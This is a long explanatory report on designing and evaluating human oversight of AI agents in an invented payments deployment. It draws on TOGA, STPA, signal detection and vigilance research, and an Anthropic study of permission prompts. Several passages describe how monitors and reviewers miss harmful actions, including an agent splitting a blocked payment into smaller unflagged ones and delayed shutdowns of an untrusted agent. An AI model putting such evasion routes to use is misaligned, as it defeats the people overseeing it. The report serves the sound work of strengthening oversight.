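Work domain analysis comes first because the work environment limits what anyone can do. Analysts usually describe the domain on five levels, from purposes down to physical objects. Each level provides the means for the one above it, so an analyst looks down to see how something happens and up to see why it is there. The "physical" objects in the invented deployment are mostly digital.

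| Level | Invented deployment |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Do customers' office work; keep their money, records and private data safe |
| Values and priorities | Every payment traces back to a customer's authorisation; few legitimate actions blocked; short delays; compliance with the law |
| General functions | Authorising, paying, keeping records, communicating, restoring what was lost |
| What the objects can do | A held payment can be cancelled, but a completed one may be gone; a backup can restore a record; a sent message stays sent; a permission can rule out an action |
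| Physical objects | Bank accounts, invoices, supplier records, customer requests, mail servers, backups, permission lists, logs |

Even a table this short can reveal problems that past flags would not. Supplier records contain the account numbers used for later payments, so an agent that changes one digit in a record redirects money without making a payment, and the next payment to that supplier will look normal. A field study will not find this problem if nobody has tried it yet, but the analyst can find it by asking which objects the function "paying" depends on. The table also lists no way to take back a message, so the team has to catch messages that leak private data before they are sent.

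The table omits the agents, the monitor and the reviewers because work domain analysis leaves out whoever acts in the domain. Most of the table should therefore stay accurate when the AI model changes, since banks will still settle payments in the same way.

This is a difficulty for oversight because the agents are also part of what the team has to deal with. If the analyst leaves them out, the table omits the main source of danger, but describing their habits would put it out of date within weeks. A reasonable compromise is to use the permission lists to record what the agents can access, and leave out what they tend to do. Naikar and colleagues say that more research is needed on how the framework should represent "intelligent" machines.

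### Collaboration or supervision

Naikar and colleagues argue that designers have relied too much on models of one person using one machine for one narrow task. A common example is a ten-level scale of automation that runs from fully manual to fully automatic. On some of the middle levels, the machine proposes an action and a person approves or vetoes it. Naikar and colleagues doubt that people can always judge these proposals in time, since grandmasters of chess and Go have sometimes been unable to tell soon enough whether a computer's move was brilliant or a mistake. On the higher levels, the machine acts largely by itself, which is unsafe because AI systems fail or make things up.

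They conclude that people and AI systems in complex settings will increasingly have to solve problems together, and that having people watch machines and step in will not be enough. Nobody can plan the division of work completely in advance, so the group must be able to reorganise itself as events unfold. In their invented ambulance service, the software sends the nearest crew trained in resuscitation to a heart attack. A dispatcher sees that a less qualified crew is closer and sends both, so that help starts sooner. In another example, a driver gets round a blocked road by crossing a golf course, and the software plans a new route from there.

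The argument rests partly on field studies of people. In one study, most of the emergency workers interviewed said they had broken standard procedures to serve the operation's larger goals. Crews on US aircraft carriers shifted from a strict hierarchy to informal arrangements when conditions required it. These findings are good reasons not to write a procedure for every flag. A reviewer who notices the same odd account number in three flags should be free to call an engineer before finishing the queue.

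But the argument should not extend to the agents the team oversees, because reviewers cannot assume that an agent shares their goals, whereas the dispatcher can assume this of the ambulance software. If tasks move freely between agents and reviewers, an agent could help decide whether its own payment is legitimate. Some rules within the team should also stay fixed. The task statement requires both a manager and an engineer to agree before the agents restart, and that rule is most useful in a crisis, when people will be tempted to improvise. The comparison with chess also fits specialised code better than payments, because reviewers can often check a payment against the customer's request.

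### The envisioned world problem

Field studies can only observe existing work, but designers of a new system need to know about work that does not exist yet. Introducing the system will then change the work again. David Woods and Sidney Dekker called this the envisioned world problem, after studying plans for future air traffic control. They argued in *Anticipating the effects of technological change* (2000) that new technology changes what people do, what counts as expertise and how things go wrong.

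They described four difficulties with plans for how people will work in the future. Different people imagine the future differently. Each version leaves out much of what the work will involve. The plans can lose touch with evidence about how technology affects people. And people who promote a plan tend to be too confident that it will have the effects they predict and no others.

All four are present in the invented company before it hires its first reviewer. The head of operations may picture reviewers as investigators, while the head of engineering sees them as people who label examples to improve the monitor. Neither has worked out what happens when a reviewer suspects fraud and the customer doesn't answer the phone. Both may assume that adding reviewers can only make the service safer. But once customers hear that a team is checking payments, some will probably stop checking their own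 invoices. The reviewers would then be the only check on those invoices, and a study done before launch could not have observed this change.

An established team has a milder form of the same problem, because observations made with one version of the agents may not apply to the next.

### Ways to study work that does not exist yet

One method is to have experienced people act out how they might work in the future. Sharp and colleagues ran two "Future Technology Workshops" with first-aiders at the Open University, who used simple materials and electronic devices to build models of tools they wanted and explained them through role-play. The researchers drew 64 requirements from the sessions, including a diagnostic kit that switches on when picked up. Such workshops are quick and use what people know about their jobs. But people asked to imagine a helpful tool will mostly describe it working,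 so an oversight team should also ask participants to play an agent trying to get a bad payment past a reviewer.

Another answer is to start from constraints that will hold whatever tools people use in the future. Miller and Feigh, in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, applied cognitive work analysis to spacewalks on future deep-space missions. Up to July 2016, 28% of spacewalks had run into significant incidents that required immediate help from specialists on Earth. A radio signal from Mars takes between 4 and 20 minutes to reach Earth, so a crew there could not get that help in time. Miller and Feigh recommend first imagining the future work with today's tools, to see where they fall short, and only then proposing new technology. Designers who start with the technology tend to produce systems that users have to work around.

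The invented company could do the same exercise on paper. If it expects 10,000,000 actions a day next year and the monitor flags the same share, reviewers will receive 20,000 flags a day. The managers can see that the present team would miss the 30-minute limit, and can discuss whether to change the monitor, the limit or the agents' permissions before anyone buys a new tool. The comparison with Mars holds only in part, because physics fixes the delay to Mars and nothing similar fixes what next year's agents will be able to do. Analysis of constraints therefore works best for the parts of oversight that depend on banks, the law and how fast people read.

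Prototypes and simulated scenarios fill some of the gap. Miller and Feigh place them on a range from realistic "staged worlds", which resemble the future job, to simplified laboratory tasks, which are easier to control but may lose what makes the job hard. A staged world is easier to build for AI oversight than for a NASA mission to Mars, because a company can copy its own software, fill it with dummy accounts, and have real reviewers handle flags from the next version of the agents before it goes live. The company can also test the claim about the customer's request in the same session.

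The weakness of simulation is that reviewers face only the frauds that its designers thought of, and they know that it is an exercise. A simulated shift also can't show whether customers will stop checking their invoices. The company can learn that only from real use, so it should start with a few customers and expand when it knows more.

There is little direct evidence on how well any of this works for AI. Naikar and colleagues cite experiments in which people performed better with displays based on some of the framework's ideas, and industrial projects that used parts of it to design teams and automation. They also say that nobody has yet shown that the framework can produce the self-organising human-AI systems they have in mind. Another obstacle is that a full analysis of a large organisation takes a great deal of work. From their experience designing teams for military aircraft, Naikar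 and colleagues suspect that the final design depended more on the overall picture of the work than on the details.

If they are right, a short analysis may be enough for a team whose AI system changes every few weeks. The invented company could draw up its work domain table in a few days, write claims for the functions it is least sure about, and test them in a simulation. The first weeks of live operation would then provide the field study that the Sharples method calls for at the start. The observer should write the agents' version on every page of notes, so that nobody later mistakes a habit reviewers formed with one version for a permanent feature of the work.

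## Modelling how reviewers, managers and machines fail together

A competent reviewer can follow every instruction and still let a fraudulent payment through. Two methods help explain such errors. TOGA, Gadomski's framework for modelling decision-makers and their organisations, traces an error back through the decisions of everyone involved. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in aviation and other hazardous industries, treats the same error as a failure of control. STPA has been used far more in practice, but TOGA covers people's motives at every level, which an STPA analyst could easily overlook.

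### How TOGA describes a decision

TOGA describes any problem in terms of a decision-maker, its environment, and the interaction between them. Gadomski calls the decision-maker an "abstract intelligent agent", a term that covers people and organisations as well as software. The analyst first sketches the whole problem in these terms. Cappelli and colleagues, writing about nuclear plants, explain that the analyst then breaks the three parts down step by step, guided by the goal of the analysis.

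In the invented deployment, the first sketch would treat the oversight team as the decision-maker. Its environment would contain the AI agents, the customers and the banks, and its interaction with them would be receiving flags and deciding whether to block or release. The next step would divide the team into reviewers, the duty manager, and the heads of operations and engineering, each with their own environment. A reviewer's environment includes the screen, the queue and the targets the head of operations sets. An analyst who started with the reviewer's screen might never consider those targets, which is a good reason to work from the top down.

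TOGA then models each decision in terms of information, preferences and knowledge (IPK). *An Approach to the Intelligent Decision Advisor (IDA) for Emergency Managers*, a 1999 conference paper by Gadomski, Bologna and colleagues, defines these terms and applies them to a fire at an oil port.

- **Information** describes the current state of whatever the decision-maker has to deal with. For example, a storage tank near the fire is exposed to heat at level 3 and has no foam on it.
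- **Preferences** are rules that rank possible states by importance. If a tanker is burning at the dock, someone who ranks the port above the ship may tow the tanker away and let it burn.
- **Knowledge** turns one piece of information into another. One rule in the oil-port software is that spreading foam on that tank lowers the heat to level 2 and raises the foam cover to its maximum. The software can attach a probability to each such result.

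A decision cycles through information, preferences and knowledge (IPK). New data change the information, which activates preferences. The preferences produce a goal, and the goal activates the knowledge needed to reach it. Applying that knowledge changes the information again. If the preferences produce no goal, or the knowledge is not enough to reach it, the problem passes to a higher level, which has its own IPK and treats the level below as its environment. The higher level may be the same person stopping to plan or, in an organisation, a manager.

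Because the model repeats at each level, Gadomski could apply it to individuals and to decisions within and between organisations. It also gives a simple way to classify errors, by whether the decision-maker lacked a fact, ranked the outcomes badly or used a wrong rule. Each fault needs a different repair. A better screen can supply a missing fact, but it won't help a reviewer who loses money by reading it.

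### One missed flag

Suppose an AI agent reads an invoice with the name of a customer's regular supplier but a fraudster's account number. The agent prepares the payment, the automated monitor flags it as "unusual", and the system holds it. The reviewer recognises the supplier's name and releases the payment without opening the customer's request, and the customer loses the money.

Until the previous week, the agents took account numbers only from the customer's supplier records, so a familiar supplier name was good evidence that the account was safe. An update then let the agents use the number on the invoice if it differed from the recorded one. The engineers described the change in their release notes, which reviewers do not receive.

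The cycle shows how the reviewer reached the decision. The flag showed a known supplier, an ordinary amount and a long queue. The company pays a bonus for closing flags quickly, so the reviewer's goal became to close this one unless something looked wrong. The reviewer's rule was that a payment to a familiar supplier is safe, and nothing looked wrong.

The same three questions apply to the head of operations, who set up the bonus.

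| | Reviewer | Head of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen showed the supplier's name, the amount and the word "unusual", but not where the account number came from | The daily report gave the number of flags closed and the average time, but no estimate of how many harmful actions reviewers had released |
| Preferences | Closing flags quickly earned a bonus. Wrongly blocking a payment brought a complaint the same day, while wrongly releasing one might never come to light | The chief executive asked every week about costs and customer complaints |
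| Knowledge | Believed that a familiar name meant a known account, which had been true until the update | Believed that a short queue meant the team was coping, and did not know that an update could change what reviewers had to check |

The two columns are connected. The chief executive's weekly questions influenced the bonus that the head of operations chose, and the bonus shaped the reviewer's preferences. Dismissing the reviewer would leave the same questions and bonus in place for the next one.

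Repairing only one fault might not be enough either. If the screen had shown that the account number came from the invoice, a reviewer who had not heard about the update might not have found that suspicious. Telling reviewers about the update would not have removed their reason to hurry, and the old rule seemed to work every day because nearly all flags are false alarms. The company should probably start by telling reviewers about updates, which is easy, and then change the bonus, which is harder but affects every flag.

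Treating the company as a single decision-maker gives a different diagnosis. The company already had the fact the reviewer needed, because its engineers had written it down. At that level, the fault is the lack of a route for passing information between two departments, which recalls Three Mile Island. The model can also cover decisions between organisations, one level higher. The customer may have stopped checking invoices because the company had a review team, while the company assumed that customers would notice a changed account number.

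The example also shows a weakness in the model. A problem passes to a higher level only when the lower one cannot produce an answer, but this reviewer produced a wrong answer. An oversight team therefore can't rely on reviewers to escalate whatever they find difficult, because the most dangerous cases may look easy. Some flags should go to a second person whether or not the first reviewer has doubts.

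IPK is also less useful for analysing the AI agent. The logs record that it read the invoice, so an analyst can tell what information it had. But nobody can look up its preferences, so an analyst who writes that the agent "preferred to finish the task" is guessing. Gadomski's group did not have this problem at the oil port because they had written the software's goals themselves.

The categories are not always clear. "The agents now copy account numbers from invoices" could count as information about the current situation or as part of the reviewer's knowledge of how agents work. Wronikowska (2013), in *Coping with the complexity of cognitive decision-making*, used IPK to classify the errors of people, organisations and human-machine systems, and stressed that the model depends on how the analyst defines the decision-maker. Two analysts may well fill in the table differently. This does little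 harm if they recommend the same repairs, but it would make error statistics based on the categories unreliable.

### How far TOGA has been tested

There is very little evidence for TOGA. The oil-port software is one of the few systems that TOGA's developers built and ran. Because the module for managing preferences still needed theoretical work, they replaced it with a fixed list of possible goals. Gadomski, Bologna and colleagues (2001), in *Towards intelligent decision support systems for emergency managers*, nevertheless concluded that their results confirmed the IPK hypothesis. The project had set out to test only how the software managed information and knowledge, so it provides little evidence about preferences, which were a major cause of the missed flag.

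The nuclear papers of 2011 and 2012 are mostly conceptual. *Cognitive decision errors and organization vulnerabilities in nuclear power plant safety management* presents a network model of errors. It also describes several kinds of situation in which a decision can begin, to help diagnose what went wrong.

The most concrete nuclear application is a prototype for TRIGA, a type of small research reactor. In *Influence of cognitive human factor on nuclear reactor safety*, Cappelli, Gadomski and colleagues (2017) combined IPK with a general model of management and a finite state machine, a model that is always in one of a fixed set of states and follows rules to move between them. The prototype reads data from the reactor's instruments, identifies the type of situation, taking the human factor into account, and suggests an action to the operator. They tried it on one simulated fault, an accidental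 change in a control rod's position, and described the trial as illustrative. A trial like this can test whether the software gives sensible advice in one case, but not whether operators make fewer errors with it.

Most published uses of TOGA come from Gadomski and people who have worked with him. Wronikowska, for example, also worked on the TRIGA prototype. A research institute in Trento and a university in Rome contributed to the oil-port project. Scopus lists 47 citations of the 2001 paper, but no independent study appears to have compared organisations that use TOGA with organisations that do not, so for now it is best treated as a useful list of questions for an oversight team.

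### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

STPA is based on STAMP, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's model of accidents. Engineers use older methods, such as fault trees, to find the part that broke. STAMP also accounts for accidents that happen when every part works as designed, because the parts interact badly or nobody has adequate control over them.

One of Leveson's cases is from April 1994, when two American fighter jets mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for enemy aircraft and shot them down, killing 26 people. *Systemic Safety and Accident Modelling of Complex Socio-technical Systems* (Qureshi and Campbell, 2009) reports that the equipment on the aircraft was working correctly, but the Army's radios were no longer compatible with the more advanced technology the Air Force had adopted. Leveson traced the failure to a lack of coordination at the highest levels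 of command, whereas an investigator who stopped at the last event before the crash would have blamed the pilots.

STPA applies the same thinking before an accident happens. It has four steps, which the invented company could follow for payments.

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people responsible consider unacceptable, such as a customer losing money. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here the hazard is that the system releases a payment the customer did not authorise. The corresponding safety constraint is that the system must not release such a payment. The analyst can add constraints for detecting the hazard and recovering from it.

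The analyst draws a control structure, which is a diagram of who or what controls what. The head of operations controls the reviewers through targets and staffing, and gets daily reports back. The reviewers control payments by blocking or releasing them, and get flags back. Each controller has a way of choosing actions, called a control algorithm, and a set of beliefs about whatever it controls, called a process model. Software can be a controller too, so the automated monitor belongs in the diagram.

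To find **unsafe control actions**, the analyst asks four standard questions about how each action in the diagram could become unsafe. The answers for "block the payment" could be as follows.

| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| What if nobody does it? | The reviewer does not block a payment that the customer did not authorise |
| What if someone does it when they should not? | The reviewer blocks a payment that the customer authorised, and a supplier goes unpaid |
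| What if it comes too early, too late or out of order? | The reviewer tries to block the payment after releasing it, when the money has gone |
| What if it stops too soon or lasts too long? | The reviewer lifts the block before the customer has confirmed the payment |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst looks for causes by working round the control loop. The missed flag is an example of the unsafe action in the top row. The next table lists ways the unauthorised payment could be sent, including some in which the reviewer does block it.

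| Where the fault lies | Scenario |
|---|---|
| The decision | The reviewer has all the necessary facts but relies on an outdated rule or hurries to meet the target |
| The feedback | The screen does not show that the account number came from the invoice |
| The route from the decision to the payment system | The reviewer presses "block", but a software fault closes the flag without passing on the decision, and the system releases the payment |
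| The response to the decision | The system cancels the payment, but the agent still has an unpaid invoice and sends the money in two smaller payments, which the monitor does not flag |

The company could not prevent the last two by improving its reviewers, because they did the right thing in both. It could instead require the payment system to confirm every block before the flag closes. It could also have each block stop further payments on the same invoice until a person has checked it.

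STPA has a much longer record than TOGA. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that it is widely used in aviation, car-making, rail and defence. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published a standard for it in 2025. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and an earlier analysis would probably have let Google avoid at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight, as were those in the accident studies. Five months is also too long for an AI system that changes every few weeks. The company deploying the system could start with its most serious loss and add the others later, which the method allows.

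### Applications to frontier AI

Mylius was among the first to apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to frontier AI. He studied an AI company whose staff use an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness for research, and focused on the risk that confidential material could leave the company. The unsafe control actions he examined included a team delaying the agent's shutdown and a human auditor passing malicious work as trustworthy. He concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and suggested using it to check the coverage of developers' existing safety measures.

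*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides AI-related prompts to help analysts find causes in each part of the control loop. The paper tries the prompts on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. It is limited to a simple control system in operation, and does not fully cover systems with several AI agents or controllers that combine people and AI. The invented deployment has both, so the prompts would be only a starting point there.

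The fullest application so far is by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. Working from public documents, they modelled a typical frontier AI company whose engineers use an AI coding agent. Their control structure has a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent, which is both a controller and something the others control. They listed six losses and eight hazards, then examined seven control actions.

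In one of their unsafe control actions, the safety team shuts the agent down too late, after it has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the problem but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. The delay matters because, according to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing agents' sessions after they end, and OpenAI reports a review delay of about 30 minutes. The invented company allows the same 30 minutes, but its system holds the payment in the meantime.

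Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and had a separate instance of the model group them into about 30 general types. Several of these types fit the missed flag: a person trusts the system because of its past performance, stands to lose something by taking the safe action, or lacks the expertise to see that something is wrong. Another type, which concerns the duty manager, is that people may be less willing to order or obey a shutdown after someone has shut down a system that was working normally.

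They also used two related methods. The first is to check early descriptions of a system for missing controllers. Applying it to developers' published safety frameworks, they found an officer who could allow temporary deployment before a full audit, but no named person who could pause or restrict use. The second, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is a way to find harm that arises when ordinary variations in people's work combine, including slow drift in an organisation's standards. Using FRAM, they also noticed that when a company replaces its model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight while the monitoring is still set up for the old model. The reviewer's rule about familiar suppliers failed in the same way. FRAM is normally based on the assumption that technology varies little, which Carlucci and colleagues had to drop for AI agents.

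This work shows that analysts can apply STPA to AI systems without much adaptation, but not yet that doing so prevents harm. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank the hazards they found, and without operational data they could not confirm that any of them occur in practice. They also acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards, and that a language model can skew which scenarios people consider.

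*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools, treating both the language model and the on-call engineer as controllers. The hazards include unlogged calls to the model, tampered descriptions that steer the analysis, and reports issued with unresolved errors. A company that uses AI to speed up its own STPA should include that AI in the control structure too.

### What each method finds

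An analyst using TOGA would miss the two scenarios in which the reviewer blocks the payment and the money leaves anyway, because TOGA is designed to find faulty decisions and those decisions were correct. TOGA also has no standard question about timing, so an analyst could describe everything the duty manager knew and wanted without noticing that the order to halt would arrive too late. With STPA, the analyst checks the timing of every action. STPA also works well before launch, when the company has no missed flags to trace.

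STPA has no separate place for what a controller wants. An analyst can fit the reviewer's bonus into the control algorithm, or treat the target as an unsafe control action by the head of operations. Carlucci and colleagues did find that incentives can discourage people from taking the safe action, but an analyst who doesn't think of incentives can complete all four steps of STPA without mentioning them. TOGA requires an entry for preferences at every level. An analyst filling in the chief executive's entry would have to write that the weekly questions were about costs and complaints, never about missed fraud.

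The invented company should therefore use STPA as its main method and borrow the IPK questions for the last step. The analyst would ask what each person in the control structure could see, what that person gained or lost by acting, and what that person believed about the agents. This adds little work and doesn't depend on TOGA's larger theoretical claims.

Most of the analysis should still hold after the agents are updated, unless they gain new permissions. The entries on what people believe about the agents are the most likely to go out of date, so the head of engineering should check them before each release and tell reviewers which of their rules no longer hold. In the example, one sentence about account numbers might have stopped the payment. Neither method estimates how often reviewers would still miss such a payment.

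## Estimating how many harmful actions reviewers will miss

The automated monitor in the hypothetical deployment flags 9 of the 10 harmful actions each day. If reviewers recognise 80% of those, the team stops an average of 7.2 a day. If they recognise 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured among paid testers in 2026, the team stops 1.2. The daily report counts closed flags, so it could look much the same in both cases. Laboratory experiments, Anthropic's study and the nuclear industry's error tables give some idea of where a real team might fall between these figures.

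### Signal detection theory

A reviewer who blocks a harmful action scores a hit, and one who releases it makes a miss. Blocking a legitimate action is a false alarm, and releasing it is a correct rejection. (The monitor makes false alarms of its own, the 1,991 harmless flags, so "wrong block" is clearer for the reviewer's mistake.)

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, explains how hits and wrong blocks are connected. Each flag gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of harm. Harmful actions give more on average, but the two kinds overlap, since an honest payment can look odd and a forged one can look ordinary. The reviewer blocks when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from harmful and from harmless actions, measured in standard deviations. If both kinds follow a normal curve with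 the same spread, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(wrong-block rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. For a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful flags and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones, d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. The table keeps that sensitivity fixed and changes only the reviewer's willingness to block.

| Harmless flags wrongly blocked | Legitimate actions blocked per day | Harmful flags caught | Harmful actions stopped, out of 10 |
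|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 80% | 7.2 |
| 1% | 20 | 56% | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 27% | 2.5 |

The reviewers can still tell fraud from honest business as well as before, but they have become more reluctant to block. A manager who saw detection fall from 80% to 27% might mistake this for a loss of skill and order more training. *Beyond detection rate* criticises research on attention for the same mistake, because a detection rate alone hides this kind of bias.

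Some reluctance to block is rational because there are about 221 harmless flags for each harmful one. If a wrong block is as bad as a wrong release, a reviewer should block only when a harmful action is at least 221 times as likely as a harmless one to produce the evidence. If a wrong release is 221 times as bad, the reviewer should block whenever a harmful action is more likely than a harmless one to produce the evidence. The company therefore influences the criterion through what it rewards and punishes, and the speed bonus in the missed-flag example moved it in the wrong direction.

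*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and point out that overseers need cues they can access and notice in time. Sensitivity (d′) therefore depends on both the reviewer and the screen. If the screen leaves out the customer's request, even an excellent reviewer will have a low d′.

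Reviewers may not notice that they lack the evidence they need. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents as they worked. They actively tested and checked the agents' work, but none of their checks produced the evidence needed to spot a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot, so a company can't estimate its miss rate by asking reviewers how confident they are.

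### Long watches and rare targets

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand missed more of them after the first half hour. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed, as well as Mackworth's finding that urging people to be especially attentive made no difference.

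Researchers still disagree about what declines as people keep watch. One 1963 paper concluded that watchers became more reluctant to respond, and another from that year concluded that they lost sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues later argued that many experiments cannot separate the two. If people make almost no false alarms from the start, growing reluctance can reduce only their hits, which looks like lost sensitivity. Thomson's team asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words, and gave one group some tempting wrong answers, such as animals without four legs. When the team analyzed only the responses to real targets and tempting words, sensitivity held steady while reluctance grew. A third possibility is that people stop paying attention altogether for short periods. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary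 by job.

An oversight team would need to know the main cause, because a clearer screen will not help a reviewer who has stopped reading it. The comparison with Mackworth's watchers is loose, though, because they had to catch a brief event, while a flag stays on the screen until the reviewer decides.

Research on rare targets fits reviewers' work better. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets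 from non-targets did not change reliably. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

The true effect may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished. In most of the studies, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, and few studies went below 1%. In the invented deployment, only 0.45% of flags are harmful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates among working professionals as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

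The explanation is also in dispute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that when people rarely find anything, their minds wander more often, and they miss targets while this happens.

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Reviewers of AI agents get more lopsided feedback, because they hear about wrong blocks much more reliably than about wrong releases. This will probably make them even more reluctant to block actions.

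There is also evidence that experienced watchers come to respond about as often as targets appear, which Klein and Feltmate call probability matching. The invented team would then block nine actions a day. With a d′ of 2.5, only three or four of those actions would be harmful, and the rest would be legitimate. A manager who somehow knew that nine flags a day were harmful might still mistake the matching totals for accuracy.

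### Anthropic's permission study

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated classifier would make most of these decisions by default for many subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including a controlled experiment on how well people catch a dangerous command.

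A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. They worked in a test environment, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approved commands did not run. Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

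Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these percentages come from different groups of people. The group that had already answered at least 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop.

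Anthropic also found that, in real use, users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. The 3% alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless and users should approve them. The 39% suggests that people push back when asked a larger question about work they care about, although some may reject a plan as a matter of taste. Nearly half of the users of the command-line version had also written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

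In a separate analysis, Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which the classifier decided. Anthropic did not assign users to either mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

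The experiment is an imperfect guide to how oversight teams perform. The testers were not trained overseers, they were not working on their own projects, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could hurt anyone. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it was justifying a product change and the classifier was its own. These limits cast doubt on the exact size of the gap, but their effects would have to be very large to explain a difference between 13.6% and 89%.

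Anthropic also does not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so nobody can calculate d′ for either. The testers may have failed to see the danger, or they may have noticed something odd and clicked "approve" anyway. A classifier could catch 100% of dangerous commands by blocking everything, although Anthropic's would hardly be usable if it did.

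The invented company's reviewers should do better than the testers in some ways, because reviewing is their job and they are trained for it. But their task is also harder, because a forged invoice is meant to look ordinary, whereas the testers saw a clearly dangerous command. Reviewers will also have checked fifty flags well before the end of a shift. At the late-session rate of 5%, the team would stop about one harmful action every two days, so 13.6% is not a safe worst-case estimate.

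If detection falls as people answer more prompts, sending reviewers more flags can make the service less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument about systems that pause an AI agent's risky actions for human approval. Suppose the invented company doubled its flags to 4,000 a day and the monitor flagged 9.5 of the 10 harmful actions. If the extra reading cut the reviewers' detection from 80% to 70%, the team would stop about 6.7 a day, fewer than the 7.2 it stopped before.

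### When two checks miss the same things

Safety engineers often combine safeguards so that one catches what another misses. If each of two checks misses 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. Anthropic's figures can be used to test whether people's misses were unrelated to the classifier's.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
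| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands. If the testers' chance of catching a command did not depend on whether the classifier caught it, they would have caught about 16 of these (13.6%). They caught 6 (about 5%). If the 1,053 cases were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, Anthropic does not state how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, one or two unusual ones could account for the result.

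The likely reason is that some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and software. A second check helps most on the cases the first one misses, but those are often the hardest for both. In the experiment, adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943.

The error from multiplying miss rates was small here because the testers caught so little, but it grows as the checks improve. If two checks each catch 90% of harmful actions, multiplication gives a combined miss rate of 1%. If the second check catches only half of what the first misses, the true rate is 5%, five times what the designers expected.

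How the checks are combined also matters. In Anthropic's comparison, an action would fail if either the person or the classifier blocked it. In the invented deployment, an action is stopped only if the monitor flags it and a reviewer then blocks it. Reviewers therefore can't add to the monitor's nine catches, and they lose any that they mistakenly approve. Their job is to release the 1,991 legitimate actions that the monitor would otherwise hold up. Shared blind spots do slightly less harm here, because reviewers see only the actions that the monitor flagged. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, slightly above their overall rate.

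Reviewers could catch the tenth harmful action only by reading unflagged actions. Perfect reviewers who read 2,000 unflagged actions a day would find a harmful one about every 16 months. If they caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers did overall, they would find one every 10 years. At the testers' 5% rate on commands that the classifier had allowed, they would find one about every 26 years. A second monitor that uses different information would probably be a better use of resources.

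### Human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers have estimated human error for decades, using a set of methods called human reliability analysis. In SPAR-H, a method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the analyst starts with a standard error probability and adjusts it for the conditions of the job. The standard probability is 0.01 for "diagnosis", which covers all the thinking involved, and 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button. Adding the two, a person who has to judge a flag and press "block" would fail about 1.1% of the time under ordinary conditions.

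The analyst next rates eight factors, each with a multiplier in the method's worksheets. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) advises changing a rating from the ordinary level only if there is enough information and the factor affects performance. In the earlier example, a reviewer released a flagged payment that had a familiar supplier's name but a fraudster's account. The analyst could rate that flag as follows.

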